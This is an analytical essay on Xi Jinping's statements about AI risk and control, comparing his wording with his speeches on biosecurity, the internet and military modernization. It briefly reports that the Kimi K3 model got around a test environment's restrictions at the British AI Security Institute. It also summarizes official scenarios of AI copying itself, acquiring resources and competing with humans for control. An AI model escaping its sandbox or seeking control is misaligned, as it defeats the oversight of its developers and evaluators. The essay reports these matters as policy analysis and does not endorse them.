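Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, seems to worry about both AI's political effects and its use by hackers. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026) reports that Chen warned AI could immediately threaten the Party's hold on power. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says he also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. People could cause either kind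 of harm using AI that follows their instructions exactly.

Xi used different words for several of these concerns when he addressed China's leading scientists and engineers on 8 July 2026. He used 可控 in connection with safety and a separate term for supply. In the full text, printed in Hubei Daily (2026), he asks for 自主保障 (an independent supply) of advanced research instruments, scientific data and journals. Much later in the speech, in a section on ethics and safety, he asks for technology that is 安全可控 ("safe and controllable") and for better protection of key sites and facilities.

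When the formula appears without such clues, as it did in the April 2025 readout, a reader can't be sure which meaning Xi intended. He may have intended all of them. Sheehan and Singer point out that AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control, so an official has little need to choose between them.

### The argument of the Shanghai keynote

Xi was clearer in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He began with the young scholars who proposed the idea of AI at Dartmouth College seventy years earlier, then compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which he said had each changed how people work and live. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University praised him on state television the next day for placing AI in the history of technology and of humanity, according to *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), an English version of the programme by CGAIG,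 a Fudan University centre.

The comparison with steam and electricity implies enormous economic change, but those technologies don't make decisions, so it fits what Xi said next less well. He said that humanity had no choice but to face (不得不直面) four questions, about thinking machines, algorithms in decision-making, ethics and the widening divide. People could have asked the last three about the internet. Xi treats AI as a new kind of thing only in the first question.

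He then made four proposals, on open innovation, risk, cultural diversity and global governance. They answer most of his questions fairly directly, with measures such as new laws, common technical standards and help for poorer countries. He came closest to answering the question about thinking machines in a sentence in the proposal on risk, where he said that AI "should be a trusted tool for humanity" (人类的可信工具).

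The conference organizers had chosen a warmer word than Xi's "tool" for their official theme, 智能伙伴 共创未来, roughly "intelligent partners, creating the future together". Unlike a tool, which only serves its user's purposes, a partner can have its own. "Tool" was probably already the Party line, because *Qiushi* had published a commentary two days earlier titled 让技术永远成为人的工具, "let technology always be a human tool". The commentary, under the pen name Wen Ping (2026), describes machines that combine sight, hearing and reasoning as science fiction turning into daily life. So in official usage even a very impressive machine can count as a tool, and calling AI a tool doesn't imply a limit on the capabilities Xi expects.

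The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs kept the question about thinking machines in its summary of the speech, but left out the comparison with steam and the sentence about the tool. The sentence about the tool is the closest the speech comes to answering that question.

In the rest of the proposal on risk, Xi asked governments to take AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, pass laws, and build the same warning systems he had requested from the Politburo in 2025. He wanted them to prevent misuse and malicious use (滥用恶用) and to keep AI "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). The last phrase makes clear which meaning of control he had in mind, since it refers to humans controlling AI.

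Xi said "always" but didn't specify how closely people must supervise a machine. Li Qiang, a law professor who shares the premier's name and wrote the Tsinghua CISS glossary, borrows two tests that lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and organizes, coordinates or plans its military actions. It has "effective control" only if it directly ordered the acts in question. Applied to AI, overall control would let a system choose its own steps in a task that people had set and supervised, while effective control would require a person to order each act.

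Chinese rules for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, seem to fall in between. The Straits Times reports that in May 2026 regulators told developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and said that users should keep the final say over its decisions. These requirements would be reasonable even for systems far less capable than a person.

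When Xi described China's own record, he repeated the phrase 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable and controllable"). The official English version is "safe, secure and controllable", which omits "reliable". He also compared AI to a 千里马, a legendary horse that covers a thousand li (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and wanted it to run steadily as well as fast. Most of his sentence about China's record comes from his April 2025 speech to the Politburo. In 2025 he told officials to hurry with laws and ethical rules, and in Shanghai he said China was constantly improving them.

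### Risks inside the machine

The official translation "inherent and secondary" makes 内生和衍生 sound like a ranking by importance. Reuters's version, "intrinsic and derivative", is closer, because 内生 means arising from within and 衍生 means derived from something else.

Chinese engineers similarly distinguish flaws in a model from problems in its use. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), writing in a Chinese engineering journal, trace the risks of large language models to the models' internal complexity and to their interaction with the outside world. They group these risks under inherent safety (内生安全) and application safety (应用安全). The Chair's Statement makes nearly the same distinction for agents. It calls for strengthening their inherent safety and defusing the risks derived from their application (应用衍生风险).

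Arcesati sees Xi's use of the distinction as a possible sign that he worries about flaws in how models are designed. That seems right, because it shows that he or his drafters were thinking about more than criminals and careless users. But inherent flaws are a large category, which includes inventing court cases and learning prejudice from training data. A machine with aims that its makers never intended would be an extreme case, and Xi didn't single it out.

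In the keynote's proposal on culture, Xi wants to "shape the values of AI with humanity's common values". He was probably thinking about whose culture a model reflects, though the sentence sounds like a reference to alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. Just before it, he warns that AI shouldn't erode the diversity of civilizations. When Xue Lan discussed the proposal on television, he talked about languages and cultures that AI may not represent well.

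### How new was "loss of control"?

The word 失控 ("loss of control") appears once, near the end of the speech. Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve measures to prevent loss of control (防范失控的措施). The Chinese construction 越是……越要 ("the more … the more") ties the precautions to the pace of progress. The official English, "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", weakens this link. Xi's sentence is about a technology that keeps getting stronger, whereas a request for "controllable" AI could apply equally to one that had stopped improving.

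Arcesati calls it Xi's "first known mention of loss of control risks specific to AI". His earlier texts support the claim.

| Date | Occasion | What he said about control | 失控? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Politburo session on AI | AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable" | No |
| June 2024 | National science conference | No warning about AI itself | No |
| April 2025 | Politburo session on AI | AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable" | No |
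| 20 January 2026 | Seminar for senior officials | Xinhua's reporters mention the danger | Only outside his quotation |
| 30 January 2026 | Politburo session on future industries | New technologies might get out of control | Yes, but not about AI alone |
| 8 July 2026 | Conference of scientists and engineers | Technology should be "safe and controllable" | No |
| 17 July 2026 | World AI Conference | Measures should prevent loss of control | Yes, about AI |

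The only real complication is the seminar of 20 January, because Xinhua's reporters may have been paraphrasing Xi. He may also have used the word in speeches that are not public, so Arcesati needs the qualifier "known". Yang Xiujun's 2024 survey of Xi's remarks on AI is also consistent with the claim. It groups them under strategic opportunity, technological empowerment, ethical norms and people's livelihoods, with no heading for loss of control.

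Xi had not used the word about AI before, but his government had. In September 2024 the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework included a scenario in which future AI acquires resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. According to The Straits Times, this was the first time China had explicitly set out such a scenario. The 2025 version added a sudden "leap" in intelligence and a principle called 可信应用、防范失控, "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

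The wording of Xi's Shanghai keynote is very close to the text of this principle, which Tsinghua CISS prints in full. Both contain 可信 ("trusted"), 防范失控 ("preventing loss of control"), 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable and controllable") and 始终处于人类控制之下 ("always under human control"). Some of these expressions are older than the Framework, but finding all four together suggests that Xi's drafters consulted it or worked with people who knew it well.

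The keynote leaves out the most alarming part of the principle. Just before the phrase on human control, the Framework mentions loss-of-control risks "that could threaten the survival and development of humanity" (威胁人类生存发展). Xi may have dropped this out of tact, since he was trying to interest foreign leaders in a new organization, or because he found the scenario too speculative. Either way, his drafters probably knew that the Framework, an official text, reaches the fourth level of expectation, systems beyond humans that might escape control, and they left out that threat when they used the language around it.

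The Framework makes it less likely that Xi borrowed the language only to impress the foreigners in his Shanghai audience. Sheehan and Singer judge that its main audience was Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. They note that it came out during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations the week after. Chinese officials were therefore discussing loss of control among themselves before Xi raised it with foreigners.

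### Why raise it in July 2026?

Writing in the DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu links the new prominence of safety to Chinese models getting closer to the frontier. While those models lagged, Lu writes, decision makers saw the safety of foundation models (the large general systems that other products are built on) as a distant concern and thought it was enough to regulate applications.

The Chinese company Moonshot timed the announcement of its powerful Kimi K3 model to coincide with the conference. In August, Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at the British AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. That was too late to influence the speech, but it shows that Chinese models, not just foreign ones, can now get around their restrictions.

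Lu also points out that safety was the second of Xi's four proposals in Shanghai, whereas leaders used to leave it until the end. This evidence is weaker, because ethics and safety came last of six sections in Xi's speech to the scientists nine days earlier, after research funding and the evaluation of researchers. Xi may have moved safety up the list in Shanghai because foreign guests were present.

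Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China reads the keynote mainly as a signal to regulators, and expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can publish. After the 8 July speech, Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) had already described Xi's tone as moving from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". In August a Chinese diplomat told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation, which fits Schaefer's forecast, though the work may have begun before the keynote. Tighter rules wouldn't show that Xi expects superhuman AI, since governments also regulate medicines and aircraft.

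Schaefer notes that Xi nevertheless repeated his support for open-source AI, which could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. This support is hard to reconcile with permanent human control, because once a company releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can copy or change the model and nobody can recall it. Framework 2.0 warns that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. A leader who thought that superhuman machines might soon escape would have a strong reason to stop such releases. Xi's encouragement of them is modest evidence that he doesn't expect such machines soon, although he may think the influence China would gain is worth the risk.

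### What could get out of control?

In this sentence, Xi doesn't specify what would escape whose control. Li Qiang writes in the Tsinghua CISS glossary that Chinese authors have no established definition of 失控 ("loss of control") for AI. Li proposes that it occurs when a system fails to operate as people intended, or when people can't effectively supervise it and intervene.

Chinese speakers also apply the word to crowds, prices and political situations, so Xi might have meant social disorder. Chen Yixin's warning about the Party's hold on power shows that senior officials fear political damage from AI. But Xi said nothing in the keynote about unrest, rumours or unemployment, and the sentence is about the speed of technical progress.

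Misuse is a slightly more plausible meaning of "loss of control". Li's glossary lists as a form of 失控 (loss of control) the danger that extremists could learn from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In Shanghai, however, Xi had already named misuse and malicious use separately. In his speech of 30 January, he also listed technology getting out of control separately from data abuse. He seems to treat misuse and loss of control as different problems.

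A malfunctioning agent fits the speech better than either. Xi said that AI was moving from the digital world into the physical one, and he asked about safety when algorithms take part in decisions. Agents were also the main theme of the conference. Samm Sacks of New America, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, describes questions at the conference about whether humanoid robots should have ID cards so that officials could monitor them from production to disposal. The regulators' May 2026 guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks of agents.

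Li quotes a Chinese white paper that describes how this might happen. An agent leaves its intended course, with unpredictable physical results, because its objectives don't match what people wanted, it manages resources badly or its behaviour drifts over time. A mismatch of objectives is what safety researchers call an alignment problem, so some Chinese specialists do worry about alignment. But the description would also fit a warehouse robot with a badly written goal, so the agent doesn't have to be cleverer than its owners.

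Xi may instead have feared that AI development would outpace the laws, since the subject at the start of his sentence is the development of AI technology (人工智能技术发展). A leader who compared AI with electricity could easily have this fear.

Xi could still have meant a machine that seeks power for itself. That reading would fit the question about thinking machines, the word "always" and the overlap with Framework 2.0. But Xi never suggested that machines might surpass people, although others at the conference did. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) of Fudan University issued a report there on risk and ethics in "the age of superintelligence" (超级智能时代), so the term was acceptable at the event. State television repeated Xi's line on loss of control, but none of the experts and officials in CGAIG's version of the programme explained it.

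Arcesati understands 失控 ("loss of control") as AI systems going wrong, which covers both faulty agents and power-seeking machines, and finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as researchers abroad do. Arcesati suggests watching whether the speech leads to more technical safety research or only to tighter regulation. That would help show which of the two China's leaders have in mind, because tests and off-switches can deal with most faulty agents, but nobody yet knows how to control a machine cleverer than the people testing it.

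## Does he speak of AI risk differently from other technologies and threats?

On 14 February 2020, early in the Covid-19 outbreak, Xi told a Party commission that biosecurity had become one of the major threats to the survival and development of all humanity (全人类面临的重大生存和发展威胁之一). A Sichuan University study guide reprinted the sentence and credited it to *Qiushi*. Xi is not known to have gone as far about AI in his own words. The closest he came was the Stephen Hawking line he apparently quoted to the Politburo in 2018.

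Most of his other warnings about AI are hard to tell apart from what he says about epidemics, the internet or the economy.

### Seven fields of major risk

In a speech to provincial and ministerial officials on 21 January 2019, Xi went through the main dangers facing China in politics, ideology, the economy, science and technology, society, the external environment and the Party itself. He told them to watch for "black swans", rare shocks that few people foresee, and "gray rhinos", large and obvious dangers that people ignore. CSIS's *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks* gives the readout in Chinese and English.

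Xi mentions AI once, in the last sentence of the passage on science. He calls security in science and technology an important part of national security, then spends most of the passage on duplicated spending, scattered research teams and national laboratories. He ends by asking for a monitoring and early-warning system for technology (科技安全预警监测体系) and faster legislation on AI, gene editing, medical diagnostics, autonomous driving, drones and service robots.

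AI heads that list, and at least three of the other five fields depend on it. But the readout doesn't give a specific danger for any of the six. Gene editing was an obvious choice, since a Chinese scientist had announced the birth of gene-edited babies two months earlier. Service robots, which do jobs like cleaning floors and carrying meals, pose little threat to the country. The six fields look more like new technologies that existing laws didn't adequately cover than a ranking of dangers.

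Xi was harsher about the Party, which he said faced "sharp and severe" dangers of lax morale, lack of ability, separation from the people and corruption. He also talks about ruin when the subject is political. According to Chongqing Daily (2021), he has repeatedly explained bottom-line thinking with a classical maxim about remembering danger in times of safety and ruin in times of survival (安而不忘危，存而不忘亡). So a mention of survival in one of his speeches doesn't necessarily refer to the survival of humanity.

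His wording on the economy was milder. He told the same officials that the economy was stable but changing, and that the changes brought worries (变中有忧). He wanted markets monitored, regulators better coordinated and hidden dangers removed promptly. At a meeting on major financial risks in August 2021, Xi called finance the core of the modern economy and said it affected both development and security.

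### The internet's "greatest hidden danger"

Xi used stronger words about the internet in April 2016 than he usually uses about AI. Zhejiang Online (2016) quotes him telling a cybersecurity meeting that core internet technology was China's greatest 命门, a vital spot where a blow can be fatal. He called dependence on others for that technology "our greatest hidden danger" (最大的隐患). In January 2026, according to *Qiushi*, he used the same noun, 隐患, but said only that AI brought "some potential hidden dangers".

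In 2016, the danger Xi described was that foreigners might cut China off from their technology. He compared relying on it to building a house on someone else's foundations, where even a large and beautiful house might not withstand a storm. He returns to this fear in his AI speeches when he discusses chips and software. Fear of losing access to a technology suggests that he thinks it is valuable, but not that he thinks the technology itself will become dangerous.

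He was also worried about public opinion. In *Let a Healthy Internet Guide and Reflect Public Opinion* (China Daily, 2021, official English translation), he discusses how the internet shapes people's views of their country, society and work, and warns that a society which "finds itself in disorder all the time will never achieve success."

Xi's remedy for network threats was partly military in tone. Kankanews (2016) reports that he asked for constant awareness of threats from every direction, and for stronger defence and deterrence. His published remedies for AI risk don't include deterrence, which works only against an enemy who can be frightened off. This suggests that he thinks of AI risk as more than a matter of hostile states and hackers.

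More revealingly, Xi says in the full Chinese text of the same speech that the agricultural revolution made humans better at surviving, the industrial revolution extended their physical strength, and the information revolution strengthened their brainpower (增强了人类脑力). In this description, people still do the thinking, with better tools. But ten years later, in Shanghai, he asked what to do when machines begin to think.

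At the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit in The Hague, Xi said that nuclear energy had given human progress new momentum and had also brought risks and challenges. He wanted governments to keep nuclear materials and facilities secure. His 2025 sentence on AI's unprecedented opportunities and risks is similar in structure.

### Biosecurity, the closest parallel

Xi warned about epidemics before Covid-19. In a speech that *Qiushi* printed in September 2020, he recalled listing 16 risks in eight areas in January 2018, including infectious diseases like SARS. In the same speech, he called the new pandemic's complexity and its blow to the world economy "unprecedented" (前所未有), at a time when the damage could already be measured. He also called AI's risks unprecedented in 2025, but the readout didn't specify what they were.

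Xi's remedies for epidemics resemble those in his AI speeches. On 2 March 2020, he asked for better early warning and forecasting of epidemics, and for officials to prepare emergency guides in ordinary times. He also wanted high-end medical equipment to be 自主可控 ("autonomous and controllable"), the expression he later used for AI hardware and software.

He gave biosecurity a full Politburo study session on 29 September 2021. In the official English text, *Build a Strong National Shield Against Biosecurity Threats* (Xi, 2023), he calls it vital to "the future of the Chinese nation" and says that it might "affect and even reshape the global landscape." He then asks for:

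- a network for monitoring and early warning, with most of the effort at the grassroots
- contingency plans, rapid response and larger emergency stocks
- strict management of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes
- ethical reviews of research projects and ethics teaching for scientists

A bilingual version of the readout of Xi's speech sums up the approach as 早发现、早预警、早应对, "detect early, warn early, respond early". In April 2025 he asked for the same three steps for AI, in the same order: technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. This strengthens the case that the AI formula came from ordinary emergency planning. But he developed the approach for serious problems, and after Covid-19 he may have thought that AI could also do harm that spreads before anyone reacts.

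Xi's speeches emphasize risk when the subject is biotechnology and development when it is AI. Only one of the nine paragraphs in the 2021 biosecurity text is mainly about promoting biotechnology, and even there Xi makes industrial use conditional on strict oversight and guaranteed safety. In the April 2025 readout on AI, one paragraph out of six is about risk. Some of this difference follows from the topics, since "biosecurity" means protection against harm and "AI" is a technology. But the Politburo chose those topics. It has held a session on biological dangers, while both of its sessions on AI were largely about developing and using it.

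### The sixth point of the July 2026 speech

On 8 July 2026, nine days before his Shanghai keynote, Xi gave six instructions to China's leading scientists and engineers. The first five cover the organization of research, its links with industry, young scientists, funding and evaluation, and the sixth covers ethics and security. Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement* prints the sixth instruction in Chinese and English.

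Xi begins the sixth point by saying that developers are updating and applying "frontier technologies such as AI" ever faster, and that these technologies' "double-edged sword" effect is "increasingly apparent" (日益显现). He tells officials to balance development with security, to follow new technologies closely, and to keep technology safe, controllable and useful to the people.

In the second paragraph he turns to what they should do:

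1. Improve policies, laws and standards, and involve many different parties in governing technology.
2. Set clear ethical standards for key fields "such as AI and the life sciences", and deal with conflicts between rules and with ethical challenges (规则冲突和伦理挑战).
3. Strengthen risk assessment, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and protect critical sites and facilities better.
4. Take part in governing technology globally, publicize China's proposals, and gain more influence over international rules.

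Trivium China read the first sentence as a shift to "is going wrong". Xi's wording did change. In the longer text of his 2018 speech, he called AI a double-edged sword that "could" disrupt employment and invade privacy, and by 2026 he was describing the double-edged effect as becoming visible. But a double-edged effect includes benefits, so "is going wrong" is a little too strong.

The construction is also common. Zhou Qi and Peng Yaojin (2020), two scientists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote that biotechnology was a double-edged sword whose negative effects were gradually becoming prominent (负面影响正逐渐凸显). They were more explicit about harm than Xi was about AI six years later.

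Xi pairs AI with the life sciences, the field in which he has spoken of a threat to human survival. However, in that sentence he asks for ethical guidance in both fields. Such guidance is meant to govern how researchers and companies behave, for instance when they edit embryos or collect personal data. It would not help against a machine they could no longer control. His request for emergency response could cover such a machine, but it applies to technology in general.

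Elsewhere in the speech, Xi treats AI mostly as an opportunity. He puts it first among the frontier fields that should get major projects, and he wants scientists to use it in their research. After describing its rise, he says the situation "both inspires and presses upon us" (形势催人，也逼人). He concludes that China must move faster towards self-reliance and become a science and technology power by 2035. The pressure in this passage comes from competition with other countries.

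The readout of the speech, which Hubei Daily printed beside the full text, omits the warning about AI. Its version of the sixth point leaves out the double-edged sword metaphor and the names of the two fields, and refers only to ethical standards in "key fields" (重点领域). An official who read only this version would have taken the point as a general policy on risky technology.

### The warnings side by side

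The table compares the passages where Xi discusses each danger. The third column covers only those passages, because a speech may mention survival in another context.

| Subject and date | Strongest words | Survival or extinction? | Remedy | Place in the speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet, April 2016 | "Our greatest hidden danger" (dependence on others) | No | Constant awareness of threats, defence, deterrence | After the internet's benefits |
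| Economy, January 2019 | Changes that bring "worries" | No | Market monitoring, coordinated regulation | Third of seven fields |
| Technology, including AI, January 2019 | An important part of national security | No | Monitoring, early warning, legislation | Fourth of seven fields |
| Biosecurity, February 2020 | A major threat to "survival and development" | Yes, for all humanity | A biosecurity law, a place in the national security system | In a text on public health emergencies |
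| Biosecurity, September 2021 | Vital to "the future of the Chinese nation" | The nation's future | Monitoring, early warning, contingency plans, ethical reviews | Main subject |
| AI, April 2025 | "Unprecedented" risks | No | Laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response | Fifth of six paragraphs |
| Future industries, January 2026 | Technology "getting out of control" | No | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response | Near the end |
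| Frontier technologies, including AI, 8 July 2026 | "Double-edged sword", "increasingly apparent" | No | Ethical standards, monitoring, early warning, emergency response | Last of six points |
| AI, 17 July 2026 | "Loss of control" | No | Laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response, human control | Second of four proposals, and near the end |

Xi mentions some form of monitoring for almost every hazard, including economic ones, and early warning is nearly as common. A mention of monitoring in an AI speech is therefore very little evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is.

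Xi calls for emergency response more selectively. In January 2019 he asked for monitoring and early warning for technology but, as far as the readout shows, not for emergency response. He asked for emergency planning against epidemics in 2020 and 2021, and in 2025 he added emergency response to his remedies for AI. Covid-19 may simply have made monitoring, early warning and emergency response a standard set for any hazard.

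AI stands out most clearly in the last row. In Shanghai, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. The 2021 biosecurity speech comes closest to this when it calls for keeping China's biosecurity "firmly in our own hands", but that phrase is about which country has the initiative. A virus doesn't make decisions on people's behalf, so nobody needs to demand that it stay under human control in the same sense.

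His warning about loss of control is less distinctive, because he had used the same word about future industries in general six months earlier.

### Does shared wording hide real differences?

A sceptic could object that these comparisons reveal more about Xi's speechwriters than about Xi. Speechwriters reuse set phrases, so the same words may express either a mild worry or a grave one.

The biosecurity sentence from February 2020 supports the objection. Chen Fang, Zhang Zhiqiang and colleagues (2020), researchers at a documentation centre of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, open an article on biosecurity strategy with almost exactly the same sentence. The journal received their revised manuscript on 7 February, a week before Xi spoke. They and Xi's drafters may have used a common source, or one may have borrowed from the other. Either way, Xi probably did not come up with the wording of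 his most alarming statement about any technology-related danger.

His 2018 warning about SARS also supports the objection. It was one item among 16, and a reader at the time could easily have dismissed it as routine. Two years later China had an epidemic far worse than SARS. The text doesn't show whether Xi was seriously worried in 2018 or was reading out a list, and the 2019 list doesn't show this for AI either.

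Drafters still choose which approved phrases to use, and those choices are more informative than the phrases themselves. For biosecurity, they chose the sentence about human survival. For the Shanghai keynote, they left out a very similar expression in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which they had probably consulted. Xi therefore accepted a description for biology that he has not publicly accepted for AI.

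The omission has explanations besides his opinion of AI. In February 2020 people were dying, and he needed officials to act at once. In July 2026 he had foreign guests to win over, and AI had caused nothing comparable to Covid-19. The omission is modest evidence that he doesn't put AI in the same class as a deadly pathogen, and weaker evidence about what he thinks AI could eventually become.

The pace of legislation is evidence that depends less on wording. Xi asked for a biosecurity law "as soon as possible" in February 2020, when the legislature already had a draft, and the law was in place by September 2021. He had asked for faster legislation on AI in January 2019, yet in August 2026 a Chinese diplomat was still describing research on a broader AI law. China has passed narrower AI rules in the meantime, and a pandemic makes it much easier to pass a law. A broad AI law could also slow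 companies that Xi wants to grow. The difference suggests that, for most of this period, he thought China could wait longer for a general law on AI than for one on biosecurity.

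## What do his military speeches expect of AI?

On 30 July 2026, thirteen days after telling foreign guests in Shanghai that AI must stay "always under human control", Xi spoke to the Politburo about the armed forces. According to Xinhua's Chinese readout, he asked for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technology" (无人智能技术) and for an "intelligentized military system" (智能化军事体系). The readout contains no warning about machines getting out of control. Its demand that the gun "always" obey the Party (确保枪杆子永远听党指挥) refers to soldiers.

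Xi's military speeches could reveal a lot about his expectations, because a commander has to tell his forces what he wants machines to do. But governments keep their most ambitious weapons plans secret. If a published summary leaves out a capability, that is even weaker evidence about what he expects than the same omission in a civilian speech.

### Mechanization, informatization and intelligentization

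Chinese doctrine describes modernization in three stages. Mechanization (机械化) equips forces with tanks, warships and aircraft. Informatization (信息化) connects them through sensors, computers and communications, so that a ship can fire at a target that only a distant aircraft has detected. Intelligentization (智能化) builds AI into weapons and command, so that software might pick out a target, propose a plan or steer a drone that has lost its signal.

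The stages of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization overlap. In his report to the 19th Party Congress in October 2017 (published by CSIS in Chinese and English), Xi set 2020 as the date for basically completing mechanization, but he already called for faster intelligentization. The Diplomat (2022) interprets his next Congress report as a plan to use AI to help with mechanization and informatization, instead of waiting until both were finished.

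"Intelligentization" therefore means adding AI to the army China already has, and the term doesn't indicate how capable that AI has to be. It would cover a program that helps a drone recognize trucks as well as a system that plans a whole campaign better than any general.

### The two Congress reports

Every five years the General Secretary delivers a long report to the Party Congress. A large team drafts it, so it is less personal than a speech, but officials treat it as the most authoritative statement of policy. The military sections of the last two reports differ in how much they cover AI.

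| | 19th Congress, October 2017 | 20th Congress, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| **Stages** | Mechanization basically complete by 2020, with major progress in informatization | All three stages developed together (机械化信息化智能化融合发展) |
| **The armed forces** | "Speed up development of intelligent military" (加快军事智能化发展) | Speed up "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" (无人智能作战力量) |
| **War itself** | No mention of intelligent warfare | Study "informatized and intelligent warfare" and the laws that govern it |

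The 2017 Congress report mentioned military AI in one clause. In China Daily's English version, the clause appears next to a call for better joint operations based on a "network information system", the digital links between the services. The 2022 report mentioned intelligentization three times and was the first Congress report to describe war itself as becoming intelligent.

China's 2019 defence white paper had already said that intelligentized warfare was on the horizon, according to *Xi’s CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation*, an Australian analysis in The Strategist. The article finds the 2022 report much more specific, particularly about unmanned forces, and connects it with China's efforts to train drone pilots. That connection suggests fairly modest expectations of AI, since a drone with a pilot is still controlled by a person, even if its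 software is advanced.

The instruction on intelligent warfare is also more tentative than a headline might suggest. In the official English text of *Hold High the Great Banner of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics*, Xi (2022) tells the armed forces to study this kind of war and understand its laws, which implies that they didn't yet understand them. In the same sentence, he asks for strategies and tactics for a "people's war", Mao Zedong's doctrine of mobilizing the whole population against an enemy. If he thought machines were about to take over the fighting, he would have had less reason to mention people's war alongside intelligent warfare, although the old slogan may have been too important to leave out.

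Translations of 无人智能作战力量 differ. The official English version uses "capabilities", while CMSI (2024), from a research institute at the US Naval War College, uses "unmanned intelligent combat forces". The Chinese word 力量 can mean either. "Forces" suggests units with drones and people to operate them, and it fits the preceding clause, which is about increasing the share of new types of forces. Neither translation implies that the machines would be in command.

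CMSI has also translated articles from a series in the Chinese navy's official newspaper that explained the Congress report and intelligent warfare to sailors. One, by Zhang Long, is titled "The 'Cans' and 'Cannots' of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence". So the navy was teaching its personnel that AI had limits while also passing on Xi's order to speed up intelligent forces.

### March 2024

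Each March, Xi addresses the military delegates to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. His speech on 7 March 2024, about "strategic capabilities in emerging areas" (新兴领域战略能力), is his most detailed published speech on military technology. Accounts of the speech differ on whether he mentioned AI.

- In the Chinese readout, one of the six delegates who spoke before him discussed "advancing the application of artificial intelligence" (推进人工智能应用). Xi himself then used a broader term, asking for better coordination of major projects in "intelligent science and technology" (智能科技) and for wider use of advanced results.
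- Xinhua's *Xi stresses deepening reform to comprehensively enhance strategic capabilities in emerging areas* (2024), the official English version, mentions the delegates' discussion of AI but drops Xi's own sentence.
- In the South China Morning Post, Wang and Liu report that Xi listed "artificial intelligence applications" among the key areas.

The newspaper's version comes close to what Xi meant, since 智能科技 surely includes AI, but its wording matches the delegate's topic better than what Xi said. Someone who read only the official English would conclude that Xi said nothing about AI.

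His sentence on intelligent technology came last, after sentences on the sea, space and cyberspace. He asked the military to combine preparations for conflict at sea with defending China's maritime claims and developing its marine economy. He wanted a system of defence for cyberspace. On intelligent technology, he asked only that the projects be well run and the results put to use, which is how an official might talk about any promising field of engineering.

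He gave more attention to moving technology from industry into the army. He wanted "new quality productive forces", his slogan for high-technology industry, to merge with "new quality combat capabilities" (新质战斗力), so that each would advance the other. He also asked for a quick way to turn advanced technology into equipment. *Xi Jinping Sees AI, Unmanned Tech Boosting Military's Capabilities* (Yang, 2024) reports that analysts thought the combat slogan signaled a focus on AI and high-tech warfare, and possibly plans for unmanned ships and submarines.

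If military AI is to come from civilian industry, Xi has little reason to expect much more of it than of AI in the economy. His remarks on industry fit a technology about as important as steam power or electricity, and the 2024 speech applies the same view to weapons. Secret military projects may still aim for more capable AI.

### The speeches of 2025 and 2026

Xinhua's *Xi calls for successful conclusion of five-year plan for military development* (2025) covers the next address, on 7 March 2025. Xi again asked for new quality combat capabilities and the rapid use of advanced technology, this time without naming AI. Most of the speech was about finishing the five-year plan on time, managing projects properly and stopping corruption. DeepSeek had released its most famous model less than two months earlier, but the English summary gives no sign that this changed what Xi expected of military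 AI. This is weak evidence, however, because the English version of the 2024 speech left out his one sentence on the subject.

Xi's address of 7 March 2026 was mainly about loyalty. Xinhua's *Xi stresses enhancing political loyalty in military to advance defense modernization* (2026) quotes no remark on AI. Xi said there was no place in the military for the disloyal or the corrupt, and he wanted "modern weaponry and equipment" in the hands of politically committed people. Xinhua mentioned one other member of the Central Military Commission at the session, whereas the Chinese readout two years earlier had listed four.

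That line about weapons is the closest these speeches come to a view on who should control military technology. Xi worries about the person holding the weapon, whereas someone preoccupied with machines that choose their own aims would also want to know about the weapon itself.

Xi returned to technology at the Politburo session of July 2026. After a lecture by Sun Zheng of the Central Military Commission's strategic planning office, he said that combat capability was the ultimate test of modernization. He then gave the instructions on unmanned technology and one on the network information system. The goal, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), is to "gradually establish an intelligent military system".

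"Gradually" (逐步) is the most informative word in the passage. Xi was setting priorities for the five-year plan that runs to 2030, and he described intelligentization as something to build piece by piece. If he thought that machines able to outthink generals might arrive by 2030, he would more likely have called for urgency, or for a plan to cope with an enemy who got them first. But "gradually" is a word that the leader of a large bureaucracy might use whatever he expected, and Xi would probably not have announced a crash programme in a press release.

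The published texts don't show whether Xi holds his own generals to the human control he asked of foreigners in his Shanghai speech. The readout of the July session gives technology one sentence, and readouts of other speeches have left out whole lists of dangers, so this one may have left out a similar warning. But he has not publicly ordered the armed forces to heed his Shanghai warning, though theirs are the machines that could kill people most directly if they got out of control.

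### Faster decisions, or machines that outthink commanders?

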